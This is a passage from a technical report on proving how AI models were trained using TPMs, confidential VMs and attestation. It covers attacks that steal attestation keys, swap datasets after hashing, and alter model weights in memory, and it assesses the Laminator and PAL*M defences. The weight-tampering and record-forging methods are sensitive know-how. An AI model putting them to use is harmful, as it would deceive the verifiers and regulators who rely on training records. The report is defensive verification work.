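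Eclypsium sells products for the problem it demonstrated. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN, and both considered them credible. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Both positions can be right, because the demonstration shows how much damage an attacker can do on a badly configured server, but it doesn't show a way through protections that are switched on. The supporting devices may not be the most likely route, since *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

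Hashing the model file on disk would not have revealed the attack, because the attacker changed only the copy in memory. A TPM quote would probably not have revealed it either, because the PCRs contain hashes that software took when it loaded each file, and a later write to memory sends no command to the TPM to update them. On a physical server, the boot log might have shown the misconfiguration, because PC firmware should record in PCR 7 that its protection against direct memory access is off. However, AICert's sample file omits PCR 7, and a virtual machine's own TPM would not reflect the physical server's setting.

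Attestation of the supporting devices would reveal altered firmware, but not an intruder who logged in to genuine firmware with a stolen password. Measured software could also periodically hash the weights in memory and compare the result with the hash of the original weights. The more direct defence is to run the model in a confidential virtual machine with the GPU in its protected mode, which should prevent other devices from changing the weights. The verifier could confirm from the attestation reports that these protections were on.

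The demonstration used trained models, whose weights should stay the same. During training, the weights change at every step, so the server has no fixed hash to compare them with. An attacker could alter the weights once, and later steps would build on the altered values. The server would then correctly record the hash of the final weights. A verifier could discover the change only by repeating the affected steps, and only if the builder had made the run reproducible.

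## What happens to the record if the hardware or its cryptography is broken?

Someone who steals an attestation key can sign a record of a training run that never happened, and the record will pass every cryptographic check. Researchers have taken such keys from server processors with equipment that costs less than $1,000. The cheapest attacks need physical access to the machine, which a developer who trains on its own servers already has.

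### What a thief can do with the key

A thief who has the private half of an attestation key can sign a quote containing any PCR values, nonce, clock reading and reset counters. The thief can invent an event log that lists a harmless dataset and copy the boot measurements from an uncompromised machine. The log will replay correctly, and the nonce will be fresh because the thief signs after receiving it.

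A stolen key also casts doubt on true records. If a TPM signed a record in March and a thief signs another in June with a March date, a verifier can't tell from the signatures which one is genuine. A developer could also disown a true but embarrassing record by claiming that somebody had stolen the key.

The damage depends on which key is stolen. Theft of one virtual TPM's attestation key affects only the records that the key signed or could have signed. Theft of the key in an Intel or AMD processor is worse, because the attacker can use it to vouch for virtual TPMs that never existed. Theft of a manufacturer's root key would be worse still, but none of the attacks below obtained one.

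### From TPMs to server memory

Two older attacks targeted TPMs directly. TPM-FAIL (2019) recovered elliptic-curve signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and a chip made by STMicroelectronics by measuring how long each TPM took to sign. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the attack needed no physical access. Both companies fixed the flaw. In 2023, faulTPM extracted the secrets of firmware TPMs in AMD's consumer processors by briefly disturbing the processors' power supply. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, class it with attacks that usually require opening the computer's case.

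In 2025 three attacks broke the protection that confidential virtual machines and other TEEs depend on. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The table combines details from KU Leuven, SecurityWeek, SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
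|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Custom device costing under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | An attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Second-hand equipment costing under $1,000 | On Intel, the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys inside a confidential virtual machine |

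TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives the attack time as three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at a blockchain company that uses TEEs, gives it as about 15 minutes. An attacker who owns the server would have enough time in either case.

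The Intel machines in these experiments had up-to-date firmware. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they took their key from a machine "in fully trusted status", and Chuang and colleagues did the same with TDX. Intel's checking software would have given a forged report the best possible rating.

Chuang and colleagues' AMD result matters for training records, although they did not extract the chip's own attestation key. A virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine keeps its attestation key in the same kind of encrypted memory that they attacked, so a similar attack could plausibly reach it.

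The weakness is that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same value, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values. Intel's older SGX for consumer machines varied the encryption at every write, but according to Chuang and colleagues it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server version was meant to reach a terabyte. Sakurai writes that a real fix requires new hardware.

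Intel (2025) replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with this kind of physical access. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, but recommended an integrity mode on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats the later TEE.fail attack as "out of scope". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise rules out a mitigation.

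Vendors sometimes patch physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that required physical access and fell outside the company's threat model, but AMD still released firmware against it in December 2025. Firmware could help in that case, but it can't change how a processor encrypts memory. The attack on Intel TDX in *DDRop* shows that interposers were still useful to attackers in 2026.

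### Attacks that need only software

Cloud companies can restrict physical access to their memory slots, but this doesn't stop attacks that run as software on the host. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one called Fabricked. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives a malicious cloud host full read and write access to virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, can forge their attestation reports, and worked every time. Shen and Qin report that AMD has issued firmware updates for this and related flaws.

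In May Shen and Qin published BadFuse, which goes after a deeper secret in AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed these chips so that breaking old firmware would not help an attacker forge reports from new firmware. Each chip contains a secret root seed, s. For firmware version v, it derives the signing key from

s_v = H^(255−v)(s)

which means applying the hash function H to s 255 − v times. Version 20 gets a seed hashed 235 times, and version 21 gets one hashed 234 times. An intruder who breaks version 20 can hash its seed again to get the seed for version 19, but cannot reverse a hash to get the seed for version 21. The actual design repeats this for three layers of firmware.

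The scheme fails if someone gets s itself, which Shen and Qin extracted using only software. Whoever has s can sign a report for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw used to extract s. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which the host's owner has.

AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary, because BadFuse first requires another attack, MilanLaunchy, which relies on flaws already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* explains that the company mitigated MilanLaunchy in 2021 and that the attack does not work on firmware released since. This answer is reasonable for a customer whose cloud provider keeps its machines updated, but it does little for a verifier who distrusts the owner, because the owner could install the old firmware, extract the seed and then sign reports that appear to come from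 the new firmware. For a training record made on the prover's premises, the safest policy is to reject evidence from Milan processors.

### False certificates for TPM keys

A forger could trick a certifier into certifying a new attestation key instead of stealing an existing one. In August 2026, the TPM standard's reference code turned out to have two flaws that made this possible. Many manufacturers base their products on this code.

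The certifier's procedure depends on a secret that the TPM should release only if the attestation key is in the same TPM as the endorsement key. Either of two flaws in the TPM reference code can let an attacker obtain a certificate for a key that the TPM does not properly protect. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes the first, in which the code does not properly separate keys from other objects in the TPM's working memory. The group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes the second, in which decryption time leaks information about the secret. Both flaws affect every revision up to version 184, the one before the current standard.

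CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) notes that an attacker needs privileged access to the TPM's commands. TechSpot therefore plays down the danger to machines exposed only to the internet. But a prover normally has privileged access to its own machine, so this requirement does not protect training records.

AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* confirms that the company's firmware TPMs are affected. TechSpot's list of affected products includes Ryzen desktop processors, Threadripper workstation processors and the small EPYC 4004 and 4005 server series. Fixed firmware for most of them had been available since at least May, three months before the public learned why it was needed. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) calls its patches for the timing flaw "best-effort minimal fixes".

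Updating a TPM prevents new false certificates but does not cancel old ones. A certifier that issued attestation-key certificates to vulnerable TPMs therefore has to revoke those certificates and repeat the certification procedure after the update. The flaws probably matter less where a cloud provider certifies the keys of its own virtual TPMs directly, without that procedure.

### When the prover owns the machine

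Chipmakers designed confidential computing for customers who rent a machine and distrust the software its owner runs on it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, explains that these customers don't have to trust the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor, but must still trust it not to tamper with the hardware it hosts. When a developer trains in its own server room, the prover is also the physical host. The verifier then has to assume that the prover won't tamper with the machine, although the record was supposed to make trust in the prover unnecessary.

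Standard severity ratings also assume an attacker other than the machine's owner. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) lists an attack that can extract a key used for elliptic-curve key exchange from a TPM. The flaw scores only 3.8 out of 10, partly because the attacker has to be physically present. A verifier who is worried about the owner should not treat that requirement as reducing the risk, because the owner has physical access to the machine.

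The attack is also cheap for a dishonest owner compared with the training itself. Chuang and colleagues built a memory interposer setup for under $1,000, and they note that earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Either sum is small beside the $2.75 million that the main Olmo 3 run would cost at rental prices. One stolen key is enough to sign any number of false records. The prover can take the key from a second-hand server with the right processor, without attacking the training cluster, and use it to sign a report about a machine that doesn't exist.

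*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the best case for relying on physical security anyway. It describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack is "loud" because someone has to get the device past the guards, install it in a live server and retrieve the data, and each person involved could become a witness. It concedes that a brief visit by an insider would be enough.

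This argument is convincing for a small company that rents from a large cloud provider, but much weaker for a developer with its own data centre, where the guards work for the prover. A large fraud would still carry some risk because employees could report it, but one trusted engineer with a spare server in a locked room could probably carry out the whole fraud unnoticed.

A verifier who relies on a third party's data centre needs evidence that the machine was there, and ordinary Intel TDX evidence does not show this. According to the essay, someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce a report that looked just like one from Google's cloud, because nothing in the report carried Google's signature. On Azure, the certificate for the virtual TPM's attestation key links the machine to Azure's cloud.

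Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a more general method called TEE Anchor. It uses the unique identifier of each processor:

1. The organisation that manages a machine reads the identifier from evidence signed by the chipmaker.
2. The organisation signs a certificate containing the identifier.
3. The verifier checks the normal attestation report and compares its identifier with the one in the certificate.

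A key stolen from a different processor fails this comparison, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Sakurai contrasts this with schemes that also require a TPM quote, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, but the difference hardly matters for a record made once per training run. Intel offers a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

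Neither method helps if the organisation that signs the certificate is also the prover. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. A data centre operator or inspector whom the verifier trusts has to sign the certificate and keep the prover away from the hardware.

The order of an inspector's steps also matters, because sealing the case does not protect a key that the prover has already copied. According to the essay, resetting an Intel server's SGX data to its factory state gives the machine a new identifier, which invalidates old endorsements. An inspector could therefore reset the machine, certify the new identifier, and then seal the case for the whole run. This kind of reset would not replace a stolen root seed in an AMD processor, because the seed is stored in the chip's fuses, so the inspector needs to know who has had access to the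 chip since it was new.

### Updates and revocation

A firmware update protects future records if the verifier can tell that the machine had installed it. AMD designed its fix for a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor) so that a confidential virtual machine can use the attestation report to confirm the fix is installed. The verifier can then reject reports from machines without it. This works only while the signing key is safe, because someone with a stolen key can sign a report containing any version number.

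An update does not fix existing records. Suppose a record from 2024 includes a checking service's verdict that the machine's firmware was up to date. If researchers publish a flaw in that firmware in 2025, the verdict was correct when issued but is no longer enough to show that the record is genuine. The prover should therefore save the original hardware report, the certificates and the firmware versions alongside the verdict, so that a later verifier can look up which flaws the machine had.

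Revocation deals with keys known to be compromised. The chipmaker or other certificate issuer adds the key's certificate to a public list, and verifiers then reject signatures from that key. Sakurai notes that revocation by a chipmaker can be slow, because someone has to report the problem before the company can act on it. TEE Anchor lets the organisation that manages the machine revoke its own certificate immediately.

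Key theft often goes unreported, because thieves rarely disclose it and copying a key leaves the original in place. Chipmakers could in theory revoke the certificates of every processor that TEE.fail affects, but this would also disable a huge number of uncompromised machines. Verifiers should expect those certificates to remain valid, and "not revoked" to mean only that nobody has reported that particular key.

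When a stolen key is revoked, the verifier also has to decide whether to trust records the key signed before the theft. Rejecting them all would invalidate an honest developer's records. If the verifier instead accepts every record dated before the theft, the thief can backdate forged ones, so the date has to come from someone other than the holder of the key.

### What a trusted timestamp adds

A timestamping service receives the hash of a record, adds the current date and signs both, without needing to see the record itself. Its signature shows that the record existed by that date, so someone who steals the attestation key later can't produce a false record with an equally old timestamp. The prover should timestamp the complete package, including the hardware report, the certificates and the then-current revocation lists.

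Suppose a developer presents two records from servers that use Intel TDX, one timestamped June 2025 and the other December 2025. Chuang and colleagues disclosed the TEE.fail attack on October 28, 2025. The developer could have forged the December record by following a published paper, but forging the June record the same way would have required working out the attack alone, perhaps with far more expensive equipment. A verifier who looked only at the status Intel's software gave each machine could miss this difference, because both machines could have received the highest status.

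The verifier has to check a record against both what people knew when it was made and what they know now. A flaw discovered later does not make an honest record false, and it would be unfair to reject every record from before the discovery. But the flaw does reduce how much the record proves, especially if the prover had the money and expertise to find the flaw first.

An attack's publication date is at best a rough guide to when people could first use it. Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on January 6, 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until May 12. During those four months, some people knew how to carry out an attack that no public source described in detail. A timestamp also can't correct a record that was false when it was made, or rule out that someone had already stolen the key.

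If a virtual TPM disappears when the training machine shuts down, as in Canonical's design, no one can steal its attestation key afterwards. But the processor's key remains, and a thief who took it could create a fake virtual TPM with an old date, so deleting the virtual TPM works best with a timestamp.

### Ageing cryptography

The attacks described so far require access to a particular machine, but a mathematical break of the cryptography would not. The TPMs in existing servers use RSA or elliptic-curve keys, whose security rests on the difficulty of computing a private key from the public one. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do that computation, and the attacker would already have the public key because it comes with the record.

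Such an attacker could also attack the manufacturer's root key and create certificates for TPMs that don't exist. The damage would extend to every record that depends on the same kind of key. If the timestamping service also used that kind of key, the attacker could forge old timestamps.

Hashes should last longer than signatures, because known quantum attacks on SHA-256 are far less powerful than those on RSA and elliptic curves. If the developer published the record's hash somewhere that nobody can later alter, such as a printed newspaper, anyone with a copy of the record could still check that it existed by the publication date and had not changed since, even after the signatures had become worthless.

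The Git commits in AICert's configuration rely on SHA-1, a weaker hash than SHA-256, and attacks on old hash functions tend to improve. If someone eventually finds a way to make a new file match an existing SHA-1 hash, an old commit identifier will no longer show which dataset the developer used. The remedy is to hash the same files with SHA-256 now and timestamp a statement that lists both hashes. Once SHA-1 fails completely, it will be too late to do this, because nobody could be sure that the files being hashed were the original ones.

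Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic curves with algorithms based on mathematical problems that are thought to be hard for quantum computers too. Version 185 of the TPM standard adds such algorithms, but the makers of chips in existing servers would have to supply new firmware, where the hardware can support it, and new certificates. The algorithms also need more space. A signature with ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, takes 3,309 bytes at its middle security level, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Many existing TPMs will probably keep their old keys until somebody replaces the machine.

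The question became more pressing on December 2, 2026, when eight companies backed a US government call to adopt post-quantum standards as soon as possible. The signatories of Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out many of the machines developers could use to make training records.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They named no algorithms and are not publishing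 their methods, so the announcement does not show whether the keys in TPMs are affected.

A developer can protect the records it already has without knowing which algorithms are weak. It can sign each complete record again with a post-quantum key held in ordinary software, and get a timestamp from a service that also uses a post-quantum signature. The new signatures would show that the record, with its original TPM signature, existed before anyone could use a later break to forge it, though they would not themselves show that a TPM was involved.

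## Is the data that was measured the data that was used?

A training record can be false even when every key is secret and every measured program works as intended. The server hashes a dataset, and the training program reads it later. If someone changes the dataset in between, the record holds the hash of the original, but the model is trained on the changed version. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

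### How a file can change after hashing

Suppose a virtual machine hashes a file of licensed novels at 9:00. At 9:01 the host, which supplies the virtual machine's disk, replaces the file with pirated novels, and training begins at 9:02. When training ends, the host puts the licensed novels back, so hashing the file again would not reveal the swap.

The host has even more opportunity to swap the data when the dataset is large. Large datasets often do not fit in memory, so training libraries leave them on disk and read records as the program requests them. The host can make the disk return the right bytes while the server computes the hash and different bytes during training.

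Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues (2008), in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, showed that programs in memory have the same problem. They attacked a login program that the machine had already loaded and measured. A kernel module changed one instruction in memory from "jump if equal" to "jump if not equal", and the program then accepted any wrong password. Unloading the module restored the original instruction, so later measurements showed no change. The attacker needed control of the kernel, and Bratus and colleagues concluded that "any hole in the OS breaks the trust". They proposed that processors should alert the TPM when something writes to measured memory, and they built a software prototype.

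AICert has this gap because its server hashes the downloaded files before Axolotl opens them. On Azure, the prover can't easily exploit it. Only measured software runs in the virtual machine, so the prover would need a security hole in the image or help from Microsoft, which AICert already assumes is honest. The gap matters much more when the prover runs the host, because the prover can then edit an ordinary virtual machine's disk or memory from outside.

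Linux offers a partial remedy that needs no special hardware. *fs-verity*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how the kernel can protect a single file with a root hash, much as it can protect a whole disk. The kernel hashes each block of the file, usually 4,096 bytes, and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree with the root hash at the top. It makes the file read-only and checks data against the tree whenever it loads that data from disk. The tree is about 1/127 the size of the file, or roughly 6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte dataset.

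Measured software could extend the file's fs-verity digest, which covers the root hash, into a PCR before training. A host that controls only the disk could then no longer substitute data unnoticed, but one that can also write to the virtual machine's memory could still change a block after the kernel had checked it.

A confidential virtual machine protects against this because the host can't alter its memory. But its disk is outside the protected area, so the software has to copy the data into protected memory, hash that copy, and train on it without reading the disk again.

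### Laminator

*Laminator* (Duddu et al., 2024) follows this rule. It runs ordinary Python programs and PyTorch, a widely used training library, inside an Intel SGX enclave. It replaces Python's function for opening files with one that reads a file into the enclave and hashes it during the read. PyTorch then reads the records from this hashed copy, so it can use them in any order.

After training, the enclave signs the proof of training. In full, this covers the description of the model's architecture, A, as well as the model M, the dataset D and the configuration T:

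Sign("proof of training", h(M), h(A), h(D), h(T))

SGX adds a hash of the enclave's initial contents, which covers PyTorch and the script that took the measurements.

The proof takes very little time to make. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which a small image classifier was trained on 50,000 pictures. Starting the enclave took 36.5 seconds, training took 514 seconds, and producing the proof took about 5 milliseconds. The full paper gives timings for six models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the running time, for the smallest model, whose whole run took 11 seconds. These percentages compare Laminator with the same job running inside SGX without it, so they leave out any slowdown from SGX itself.

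This design trains models too slowly to scale to language models. The longest run trained a text classifier with about 2 million weights on 37,500 film reviews. It took about two and a half days (3,564 minutes) because the enclave ran on the main processor, without a GPU. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has about 4,000 times as many weights.

Memory is the other obstacle. Laminator can represent a large directory of files with one short hash without keeping all the files in memory. But a program that draws records at random from such a directory may have to reload and rehash a whole file to get one record.

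### What a PAL\*M proof contains

In January 2026, a team that included three of Laminator's developers presented *PAL\*M*, a successor for language models (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the SGX enclave with a confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX and connects that machine to an Nvidia H100 GPU in its protected mode. The team assumes that an attacker, who can be the prover, controls the host's software, including the disk and the hypervisor.

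PAL\*M defines a separate proof for each kind of operation. Its definition for fine-tuning requires these measurements:

- h(M'), for the finished model
- h(M), for the base model
- h(K), for the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model reads
- h(T), for the training configuration
- h(id), for the name of the fine-tuning method
- h_D(D), for the fine-tuning dataset
- h(A), for an existing add-on to the base model, if the run starts from one
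- the GPU's attestation report.

Together they support the claim

M' = F[id](M, K, T, A, D)

where F is a fixed list of methods in the measured software. In words, the software selected the method called id, ran it on these inputs, and got M' as the result. The same definition covers quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, and some forms of quantisation need no dataset.

The tokenizer hash is a useful addition to the AICert record. If a prover changed which number stands for which word, the model would learn something different from the same dataset file.

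The function h_D depends on where the dataset is during training. If the whole dataset fits in protected memory, PAL\*M loads it and computes an ordinary hash once. If the dataset stays on disk, PAL\*M measures each record as it arrives.

### From a request to a signed quote

The verifier does not have to be present during the run. Another party, the initiator, requests the proof and passes it on later. Before any request, the hypervisor starts the confidential virtual machine, and Intel's TDX module measures its image. The virtual machine also sets up its secure session with the GPU. A run then goes like this:

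1. The initiator sends the name of the operation, a challenge value and the inputs, or says where to find them.
2. The host saves the inputs to its disk.
3. The virtual machine reads the inputs into protected memory and measures them.
4. It runs the operation with the GPU and measures the outputs.
5. It passes the operation's name, the challenge and all the measurements to the TDX module.
6. The processor produces a report that covers these values and the measurement of the virtual machine's image. It adds a message authentication code, a check value that only someone with a secret key can compute.
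7. The hypervisor carries the report to Intel's quoting enclave, a small SGX program that holds a signing key. The enclave recomputes the check value to make sure the hypervisor changed nothing, then signs a quote.
8. The host returns the quote to the initiator, along with the model if it isn't secret.

The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the virtual machine, the TDX module and the GPU with reference values from their makers. The hashes of the data and the model are worth examining only after these checks pass.

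Since the verifier takes no part in the run, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp instead of a nonce. If the prover is also the initiator, it can choose any date, so the verifier would still need an independent timestamp to know when the run took place.

PAL\*M uses Intel's report instead of a TPM, but software could also extend the same measurements into a PCR of a virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine.

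### A hash that ignores order

Training programs usually shuffle their data. If PAL\*M extended a PCR or another hash chain with each record as it arrived, every shuffle would give a different result, and the verifier could not compare it with a value published for the dataset. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which depends on the records and how many times each one appears, but not on their order.

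For a dataset with records d_1 to d_n, the hash after one pass is

MSH = h(d_1|1) × h(d_2|2) × … × h(d_n|n) mod q

Here d_i|i means the record joined to its index, q is a large prime number, and "mod q" means keeping the remainder after division by q. The software needs to store only the running product, however large the dataset is.

If q = 101 and three records, each joined to its index, hash to 5, 7 and 11, the product of the hashes is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by q. The program can read the records in any order and still get 82. A second pass over the data multiplies by the same three numbers again, giving 82 × 82 = 6,724, which leaves a remainder of 58. The verifier therefore has to know how many passes the program made.

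Now suppose the host swaps the first two records on the disk. When the program asks for record 1, it receives the text of record 2 and joins it to the index 1. This combination hashes to, say, 13, and the other swapped record now hashes to 4. The product is 13 × 4 × 11 = 572, which leaves a remainder of 67 instead of 82, so the verifier detects the swap. If PAL\*M hashed the records without their indexes, the swap would only reorder the same three numbers, and the result would be the same.

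With such a small prime, the host could hide the swap by trying different versions of the third record until one hashed to 21. The product would then be 13 × 4 × 21 = 1,092, which leaves 82 again. About a hundred attempts would probably be enough. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes this search infeasible.

The construction comes from *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, 2003), which used it to let a processor detect tampering in untrusted memory. The processor kept one multiset hash of every value it wrote and another of every value it read, including each value's address and a time stamp. After a final read of every address, the two hashes matched only if the memory had behaved correctly. The multiplicative version has no secret key, so any verifier can compute the expected hash.

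Clarke, Devadas and colleagues proved that finding two different multisets with the same hash is infeasible if the discrete logarithm problem is hard. That problem is to find x from g and g^x in arithmetic like that above. Their proof also assumes that h spreads its outputs over the whole range of the arithmetic. PAL\*M's prototype builds h from SHA-256, which produces only 256 bits, while the prime has 2,048. The proof does not cover using these short outputs directly, so a reviewer should check how the code fills the rest of the range.

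### Checking each read against a tree

The multiset hash reveals altered data only after training, when somebody compares the final value with the expected one. By then the prover may have wasted a long run on bad data. A Merkle tree reveals a changed block as soon as the program tries to read it. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a tree for jobs that use only part of a dataset and note that each lookup takes more computation as the dataset grows.

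That overhead seems small. A hash tree over 800 gigabytes in 4,096-byte blocks has four levels, so checking one block takes at most five short hashes, each of which takes a modern processor a few microseconds. PAL\*M's multiset hash took over two milliseconds per record. Running fs-verity inside a confidential virtual machine could therefore close the same gap with less overhead, though somebody would have to test it with a real training job.

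The multiset hash does have one advantage over a tree, because its final product will be wrong if a program skips half the records. A tree shows that every block the program read was genuine, but not that the program read every block.

The verifier also needs to link a dataset's published hash, usually an ordinary one, to the multiset hash. PAL\*M does this with a "proof of binding", in which measured software computes both hashes from the same data and signs them together. The software has to feed each record to both hash functions as it reads it, because if it read the file twice, the host could supply different data each time. A similar proof links the original text to the processed version that the training program reads.

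### What the measured code must fix

The multiset hash shows that the program received the right record for each index it requested. It does not record the order of the requests, which can affect the model. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention fairness as one property that reordering may change. A prover who could choose the order might also put certain examples at the end of the run, where later training would not dilute their effect.

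The measured code and the recorded configuration therefore have to determine:

- how the program shuffles the records, including the random seed
- how it groups them into batches
- how many passes it makes, with every record appearing exactly once in each.

If the configuration T contains the seed, h(T) commits the prover to one order, and anyone with the same code can work out that order. If the program picks a seed at random and does not save it, nobody can recover the order later. Even with a recorded seed, the prover could have tried a hundred seeds and published the model it liked best.

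Some common training settings conflict with the requirement to read every record once. A program that samples with replacement uses some records more than once and others not at all. Other programs discard the last few records if those records don't fill a batch. In both cases, an honest run would compute the wrong product.

The record could also include the order itself. Liu and Sharma's software-based system commits to each batch and adds the commitments to a signed chain in the order training used the batches. PAL\*M could keep its multiset hash and add an ordinary hash chain over the requested indexes. This would take little extra time, and a verifier who knew the seed could recompute the chain without seeing the data.

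### What the measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on one server with one H100. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini on a cleaned version of Alpaca with about 52,000 examples. For this they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. MMLU, in the table below, is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects.

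| Job | Overhead with data in memory | Overhead with data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, three models | 0.10–0.19% | 1.40–2.27% |
| Testing the three models on MMLU | 0.93–2.46% | 7.69–11.24% |
| Preparing 1% of BookCorpus for training | 0.44% | 37.64% |
| Computing statistics on all of BookCorpus | 0.021% | 42.5% |

The differences come mostly from how much other work the computer does on each record. The multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record for every job. Fine-tuning Llama takes 311 milliseconds per record, so the hash adds little. Counting words takes less than 4 milliseconds, so the hash is a large part of the total, but a developer has to compute a dataset's statistics only once.

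The percentages give the overhead as a share of the total time, so large overheads look smaller than they would as slowdowns. The statistics job took 577 minutes with PAL\*M and 332 without it, so it ran 74% longer. The two measures differ only slightly for GPT-2, which took 425 minutes with PAL\*M and 401 without it. The highest fine-tuning figure, 2.27% for Phi-4-Mini, does not match the run times in the paper, which give 1.4%.

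The comparison runs also used TDX, but without PAL\*M's measurements. The figures therefore exclude the overhead of TDX itself, which a developer moving from an ordinary server would have to add. Duddu's *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware* summarises the overhead of most proofs as under 5%. That is a fair summary for fine-tuning, but it slightly understates the overhead for GPT-2 trained from disk and understates it more for the MMLU tests.

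Every dataset in these experiments would have fitted in the virtual machine's 128 gigabytes of memory. The statistics job on the full BookCorpus used only 5.5 gigabytes with the data held in memory. Keeping the data in memory is the better choice for a typical fine-tuning dataset, because an ordinary hash is simpler and adds almost no overhead. The disk method is meant for collections such as the Pile, which has over 800 gigabytes of text, but the experiments did not include one of that size.

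A faster training setup would spend less time on each record, so the hash would take up a larger share of the total time unless it also became faster. Several processor cores can share the hashing, because each can multiply its own records and the software can then multiply the results together. A version of the hash based on elliptic curves cut the measurement overhead of the statistics job by 47%. Its running time depends on the data, which could leak information, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend it only for public datasets.

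### What the formal verification covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The model treats hashes and signatures as unbreakable. In the model, the attacker can read, change, invent and replay any message that passes through the network, the disk or the hypervisor.

Tamarin checked four versions of the protocol, with data in memory or on disk and with public or secret outputs. In each, it confirmed that a verifier accepts a quote only if the quoting enclave signed it and the virtual machine started from the image named in the quote. It also confirmed that the output came from the requested operation on the measured inputs, and that the keys and secret outputs stayed secret.

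The result for data on disk covers only a program that reads the records in numerical order, not the random order that was the reason for using a multiset hash. The Tamarin proof also assumes that two runs with the same multiset hash must have read the same sequence of records. The paper supports this assumption with a hand proof, but that proof shows only that each index received the right record.

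With random shuffling, two honest runs can read the same records in different orders and get the same multiset hash, so the assumed step is false. The further conclusion derived in Tamarin, that equal multiset hashes imply equal models, therefore holds only if something else fixes the order. This gives a verifier another reason to insist on a recorded seed, although it does not create a way to insert altered records undetected.

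The model also represents training as an abstract function and treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit. It doesn't cover an attacker who replaces the GPU, or bugs in the Python code that takes the measurements.

PAL\*M's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use. Duddu explicitly assumes that nobody has leaked the attestation keys. If the prover owns the server, the verifier has little reason to accept that assumption, since researchers have already extracted such keys from machines with Intel TDX.

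The prototype also assumes that the model's weights fit in one GPU's memory. For larger jobs, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could prove what it did with its own part of the dataset. Multiplying the machines' multiset hashes would give the hash of the whole dataset. They leave open how a verifier would check so many proofs and what would happen if some machines were dishonest.

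## Can a record cover training too large for one protected machine?

A training job too large for PAL\*M's single GPU runs on many machines, and each machine adds something a verifier has to check. Two systems from 2026, AFTUNE and Training Witnesses, avoid part of this problem by training on ordinary hardware and checking a random sample of the work.

### What changes with many machines

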